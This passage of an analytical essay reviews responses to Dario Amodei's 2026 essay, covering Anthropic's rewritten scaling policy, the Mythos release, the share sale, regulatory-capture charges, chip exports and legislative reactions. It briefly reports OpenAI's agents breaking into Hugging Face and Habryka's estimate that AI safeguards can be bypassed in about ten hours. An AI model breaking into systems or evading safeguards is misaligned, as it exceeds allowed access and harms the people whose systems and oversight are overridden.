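Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company had done so. He quoted Evan Hubinger, who had once called a criticism of the original policy lazy and cited the policy's commitment to pause whenever the company's ability to build models outran its safety procedures. After the policy was rewritten, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the original stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change.

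Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should drop it, but he still wanted people to hold the company to account. Mowshowitz took the same view. He said the change hurt because many people who were afraid of AI had treated the policy as a compromise, under which Anthropic could go ahead for now on the understanding that it would stop if it couldn't meet its own conditions. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in it.

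Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company wouldn't honour, and they valued the new reports. But they warned that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the added openness. They also said that if competition makes it impossible for one company to be safe alone, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation, which Amodei began to do in June.

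Anthropic (2026) has since made small fixes to the policy, which it lists in the version log. In early April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. At the end of April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

The rewrite is a good reason to discount Anthropic's promises about its future conduct, but it is weaker evidence about what Amodei believes. Four weeks earlier he had written that the policy's lines often turned out to be silly and that holding back alone would achieve little, so the new version followed from views he had already published. An opportunist would also have wanted to escape the commitment, but might have kept a promise that made the company look good until keeping it hurt the company, whereas Anthropic took the bad publicity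 before it had to.

Anthropic also kept the filters that block help with biological weapons, which Amodei says account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He had worried in the essay that companies would remove such filters to save money. Habryka guessed that someone could get around any company's protections with about ten hours of work, though he admitted he hadn't studied the question for long.

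Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. In the autumn, Anthropic announced delays of 14 days after some training runs and six weeks before another. These hardly meet that description, because its other research continues in the meantime.

### Withholding and releasing Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at exploiting flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their systems first. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards would send some requests to a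 weaker model.

Williams and Freund noted that the February version of the scaling policy had dropped its references to cyber operations, so the policy doesn't seem to have required Anthropic to hold its best product back from general sale. Anthropic gave up about two months of those sales anyway, which supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can behave carefully without binding itself in advance.

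D'Ancona saw the same decision as Anthropic "burnishing its reputation", and withholding a product because it is too powerful can be effective advertising. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The warning therefore had substance, which weakens d'Ancona's suspicion, and the decision counts modestly in Anthropic's favour.

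Two months was not long enough to repair the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical review of the company's public list of flaws. The reviewers counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. This suggests that a short delay by one company has limited benefit. It doesn't prove that the June release was reckless, since the safeguards may have kept attackers from using the new model on the remaining flaws.

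### The fortune and the pledge

When the essay appeared, Anthropic was losing money and negotiating to raise more. Ten months later its shares began trading at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. At the opening price, according to d'Ancona, the seven founders were worth $26.7 billion each on average, and about 600 other employees had more than $100 million each.

Critics say Anthropic profits from the race it deplores, and that it sold investors a share in its growth two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown. Its defenders answer that safety research on the best models requires staying at the frontier, which takes enormous sums. The fundraising is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere, since they would have needed the money either way. But it does give the company new owners who will lose money if it decides to stop.

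The pledge to give away 80% of the founders' wealth is better evidence, because it makes personal greed a less likely motive. D'Ancona reports that employees have promised 50% of their shares and that the company will add to the gifts, for a total of $390 billion at the opening price. A pledge isn't yet a donation, however, and the founders would keep about $5.3 billion each on average. A donor also keeps a good deal of influence by choosing where the money goes. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees may become major donors to non-profits that might otherwise review its safety work independently.

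Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but after the listing they still hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes. Their control is the clearest gap between the essay and the company's conduct. The founders could reply that outside shareholders would push harder for profit, so keeping control protects the mission. That may be right, but the public would have to trust a few people with a great deal of power, and Amodei says elsewhere in the essay that AI companies need careful watching because they might abuse their power.

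### Public ownership

One reader called the essay "crazy" because it never questions whether a company should build a "country of geniuses" for profit, with Amodei in charge. The reader wanted him at least to consider public ownership and democratic control. Another reader asked whether American institutions, as they stood, would make wiser decisions than Amodei. The first reader didn't think so and would have preferred to spread ownership among people everywhere, but had no detailed plan. When asked what Amodei should do, the first reader replied that a person who wanted public control wouldn't have made promises to investors that ruled it out.

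Amodei partly answers this in his chapter on the seizure of power. He fears a government that owns powerful AI even more than a company that does, because a state already has an army and police. Nationalising Anthropic in 2026 would have given Claude to the administration that wanted to use it without his restrictions. But a national government isn't the only possible public owner, and Amodei doesn't compare private control with control by an international body or with any arrangement that would give ordinary people a vote. He says that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies, and suggests that they promise not to stockpile weapons or use their products for propaganda. The owners would still have powerful AI, though these promises would limit what they could do with it.

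## How officials, policy analysts and advocates of faster development responded

Amodei wanted governments to act on the essay but expected this to be difficult. He complained in the essay that American policymakers had largely rejected even his "seemingly common-sense proposals" for export controls on chips and judicious regulation of AI. The day after publication, he made his case to Congress again in an interview with Axios. According to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei's Blunt Message to Congress* (2026), the first of his three requests was a law requiring AI companies to disclose which tests they run and what risks they find.

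### How policy analysts judged the proposals

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, reviewed the essay for the legal website Lawfare on the day it appeared, in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He accepted nearly all of Amodei's principles but thought American states were ignoring them. Legislators in Utah and Washington, for example, wanted companies that offer AI companions to remind users at set intervals, sometimes every hour, that they were using AI. Frazier saw no evidence that this would work, and thought people might learn to ignore important notices along with the useless ones. He wanted laws like these to fund research into their effects, and to expire unless legislators renewed them.

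Frazier had two main reservations. He reported that start-ups dispute Amodei's claim that exempting low-revenue companies spares them extra compliance costs. He also thought the essay did not clearly separate powerful AI from "Boring AI", his term for everything less capable. Someone who read only excerpts might conclude that ordinary software needs the same treatment as a "country of geniuses". He has a point, because Amodei's later chapters alternate between future systems and the chatbots people use now.

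Frazier made Amodei sound more relaxed than he is. Frazier wanted regulators to step in only for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", and he didn't mention Amodei's view that stronger evidence should bring proportionately stronger rules. He also cited Amodei's remarks about slow adoption to counter members of Congress who fear that whole occupations will disappear immediately. Amodei expects some companies to take years to adopt AI, but he says this will "merely buy us time". Safety researchers had complained that the essay asked for too little, and Frazier's review shows a related problem, which is that opponents of regulation can easily quote the essay's plea for surgical laws.

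*Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, from the University of Illinois Chicago's law library, called Amodei articulate about bioweapons and scheming AI but accused him of "blind spots", above all about the water and energy that datacenters consume. The review overstates its case by applying his phrase "tired old hot-button issues" to these environmental concerns, when he used it for whatever distracts politicians from AI. He does dismiss worries about water in half a sentence, without giving any figures, so environmental campaigners have reason to feel slighted.

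The library also objected that Amodei treats the race between AI companies as if no one controlled it, when people like him choose to take part. This criticism has held up better than the library's other one. In September, rival executives said within hours that they were willing to slow down together, which suggests that their choices mattered more than Amodei allowed.

Richard Murphy, a British accountant who campaigns for tax reform, thought the essay rambled but agreed that AI was gaining power faster than governments could respond. On his blog, Tax Research UK, he argued that markets reward speed and monopoly, so AI developed mainly as private property would deepen inequality. He wanted the state to treat AI as infrastructure, like energy or health, and to build public computing facilities and fund research in the public interest. He also thought Amodei had neglected care. In his view,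 AI can optimise for a goal set in advance, but a good decision about a person depends on relationships and responsibility, which he didn't think a machine could have.

Murphy's proposal is more modest than nationalising Anthropic, because public datacenters could exist alongside private ones. But it would do little about the dangers that take up most of the essay, since a public laboratory could also lose control of a system or help someone misuse it.

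Although Murphy specialises in tax, he hardly discussed Amodei's tax proposals. They contain little to discuss, because Amodei doesn't suggest a rate or say whether the tax should fall on profits, revenue or wealth. Amodei imagines AI and related companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year. A 10% tax on that revenue would raise $300 billion, while a 10% tax on profits might raise a small fraction of this if the companies spent most of their income on computing power. The choice of what to tax therefore largely determines whether the tax could support millions of displaced workers.

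### The charge of regulatory capture

Accelerationists seem to have said little about the January essay. They had already criticized Amodei, and they repeated their criticisms when he asked for stronger rules later in the year. Their best-known accusation is regulatory capture, in which an established company gets the government to write rules that keep out its competitors.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration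 on many things (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a rebuttal in which he aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Reed Albergotti of Semafor thought Sacks's theory was convenient for Anthropic's rivals, and judged from long experience of corporate dishonesty that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

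Even if Amodei is sincere, a law meant only to make AI safer can still shut out competitors. In the essay, he responds to this concern by pointing to the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which leaves most start-ups with nothing to file.

That answers the simplest version of the charge, but two difficulties remain. First, as Frazier points out, start-ups still expect higher costs. A large customer might ask a small supplier for the same documents that the law requires from Anthropic, and a fast-growing company has to prepare to cross the threshold. Second, compliance takes a larger share of revenue from a company just above the threshold than from a much bigger one. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue from a company with revenue of $500 million, but about 0.015% from Anthropic, whose revenue in August 2026 was running at $65 billion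 a year. The laws would then give Anthropic a small advantage, but hardly enough to keep out a serious competitor.

The argument resumed in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Gavin Baker, an investor, said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied on X that the company tried hard to propose rules that would slow down frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Some of its proposals exempted companies based on revenue, some based on training spending, and some covered only the most advanced models.

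Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, was not persuaded. He compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the office that issues driving licences in the US, and predicted long waits for approval. He said that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself saw its power as a reason not to centralise it.

Amodei shares part of this fear, since the essay lists AI companies among the actors that might seize power. Sacks's remedy, competition between many developers, would make it harder for any one of them to dominate the economy. But it wouldn't stop someone from using a widely available model to make a plague, because having their own models wouldn't protect the victims.

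The DMV comparison didn't fit the laws Amodei had praised in January, which don't make companies wait for permission, but it fits his later proposals better. The bill he outlined in November would let the government block a model's release, and an exemption for companies with low revenue wouldn't help a large rival whose model was held up in review. But the waiting period in the same proposal would often delay the leader while others caught up, and a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that.

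Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. A later Washington Examiner op-ed, *Anthropic Armageddon*, accused Amodei of wanting to restrict them in the name of safety, and compared this to letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval process for cheap generics. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring either would exclude open models however much their developers spent on compliance, and closed companies such as Anthropic would benefit. Amodei said in August that the rules should leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks, but the charge of regulatory capture will be hard to dismiss until he explains how they would do so.

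### Pessimism and the race with China

Accelerationists also argue that talk of danger is harmful. Four days before the essay appeared, Sacks warned that the United States could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Baker made a similar complaint in August, blaming Amodei for turning the public against AI and so contributing to opposition to new datacenters. He urged Amodei to sound more positive.

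Amodei answered that the public's hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that no glitzy marketing campaign would fix it. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered promised benefits such as curing cancer. This is a better reply than denying that his warnings had any effect, because people may well judge an industry by what it has done for them. But a chief executive who predicts mass unemployment presumably adds to their anxiety.

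Sacks argued that China won't adopt the same constraints, so every American rule gives it an advantage. Kahn pointed out that China already regulates some things more strictly, including the labelling of AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material closely. Neither comparison proves that rules for frontier AI would be harmless, since labelling a video doesn't slow research. The size of the delay matters more. Eli Lifland estimated that the waiting periods Amodei recommends would postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months. Rules that light would eliminate the United States' lead only if that lead was very short.

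The remaining objection is that the harms are speculative. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that fears of uncontrollable AI were misguided, that humans remained in control and that people had overhyped the threat to jobs (Fortune, 2025). Two months earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said (Nolan, 2025).

Sacks and Amodei disagreed less about jobs than it seemed, because Amodei agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet. Their disagreement is about the next few years. Stanford researchers had found some early evidence for Amodei's side, a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations such as programming, though other causes may have contributed. Sacks's view of control has held up less well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, accelerationists could no longer call such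 incidents hypothetical, though they could still argue that they were manageable.

### Selling chips to China

Amodei's demand to stop selling advanced chips to China was probably the clearest test of whether the government would listen. It was simple, needed no new agency, and was in his view perhaps the most important single thing to do. But a few weeks earlier, President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI, in return for 25% of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

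At Davos on 20 January, Amodei called selling advanced AI chips to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. He repeated the comparison in the essay six days later. The criticism was awkward because Nvidia was a business partner. It and Microsoft had announced plans the previous November to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted.

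Nvidia was arguing against export controls before the remark. In April 2025 the government had stopped the company from selling China a weaker chip, the H20. That cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock. The following month, Huang told investors that the policy wrongly assumed China couldn't make its own AI chips, according to Fortune (2025). Another argument for sales is that spreading American technology around the world helps America win. Amodei mocked that argument with his remark about missile casings.

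The comparison with nuclear weapons is exaggerated. A warhead has one use, while companies use the same chips for medical research and customer service, and the US government can stop future sales if it changes its mind. But the comparison does reflect Amodei's belief that enough chips would let the Chinese government run a country of geniuses.

Both sides expect China to make its own advanced chips eventually. They disagree about how soon that will matter and whether American sales would slow the effort. Suppose China makes one million advanced chips this year and doubles its output every year, and American companies would sell it another million a year if allowed. The table shows the total number of chips China would have, in millions, with those sales and under a ban. The last column assumes that a ban would spur Chinese manufacturers to multiply their output by 2.5 each year instead of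 doubling it.

| After | With American sales | Ban, Chinese output unaffected | Ban, Chinese output grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 10 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 5 years | 36 | 31 | 64.4 |

If a ban doesn't affect Chinese production, China has fewer chips throughout, though the proportional difference shrinks over time. If a ban speeds up Chinese production, it helps the United States for about three years and then hurts it. On Amodei's short timeline, a ban therefore helps the United States either way. He also rejects the assumption behind the last column, saying in a footnote that China is determined to build its own industry whatever America sells it. He would therefore oppose the sales even if powerful AI were much further off. These numbers are invented, and the two sides would mainly need to establish how a ban would actually affect Chinese manufacturers.

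The 25% share also gave the government a financial interest in the sales. Amodei warns in the essay that ties between the government's interests and those of large technology companies create perverse incentives, and this arrangement is a good example. In September he was still asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips, so he evidently hadn't persuaded the government.

### Who quoted the essay in Parliament and Congress

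Few politicians are on record as citing the essay, and the two clearest examples both used it to support policies that Amodei rejected.

On 29 January, three days after publication, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate in the House of Lords on whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he quoted Amodei's line about "almost unimaginable power" and his warning about biological weapons. He didn't mention that Amodei calls stopping the technology untenable in the same essay. He relied instead on Demis Hassabis, who had said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

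Lord Hunt also cited a precedent for setting a limit before anyone could break it, whereas Amodei wants to wait for evidence. In the 1980s a British committee under Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Lord Hunt thought the rule had helped British research by settling public concern. It was also short and precise, as Amodei wants rules to be, but nobody has found an equally clear line to draw for AI.

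Other peers shared the worry but doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable and proposed consulting on whether to compel companies to submit their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested them only by voluntary agreement. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, promised neither a moratorium nor a new law. She said the institute had tested more than 30 models and that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use. She argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI.

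On 25 February, Bernie Sanders quoted two sentences from the essay in the US Senate without naming it (Congressional Record, 2026). One forecast that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, but Sanders left out the condition that AI's exponential progress had to continue. The other described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". Amodei had written this as a warning, but Sanders presented it among statements by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others as evidence that the industry's goal was to replace workers. He then announced a bill to ban new AI datacenters. Amodei had listed such bans among proposals that wouldn't address the real concerns.

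Sanders tried again in August with an open letter telling Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to "stand by your words" and pause development. He warned that senators would act if they didn't. In October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" and accused him of taking an alarmist approach before Anthropic's share sale, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

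### What Washington did after January

The Trump administration intervened in the AI industry during 2026, mostly by executive decision and voluntary agreement. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which led the British government to study the harm that losing access to American models would do. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats complained that nobody knew what standards the reviewers applied (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Amodei had asked for simple rules with limited collateral damage, but if the senators were right, companies had got unpredictable intervention without clear rules.

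By then, Amodei had explained why he had asked for so little. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". This partly answers Ryan Greenblatt's request that he separate what governments should do from what he thought they would accept. It also means that officials who read the January essay saw a list that already left out measures he thought they would reject.

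By September, Congress had begun to discuss something more ambitious. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bill that Cruz said would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, according to Semafor. Biological weapons were the one area where Amodei had written in January that the time for targeted rules might be approaching, though the senators had many other reasons to act after that summer's events.

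President Trump's position was harder to follow. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord covers some of what Amodei proposed, but it lacks the force of law, which he considered necessary for the least responsible companies.

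In November the argument turned to whether people should ever let AI govern them. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping people in charge. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, but Axios stood by its story.

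When Amodei set out his bill on 30 November, Parks (2026) suggested in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* that the issue could reach a decisive point in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. The next day, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.
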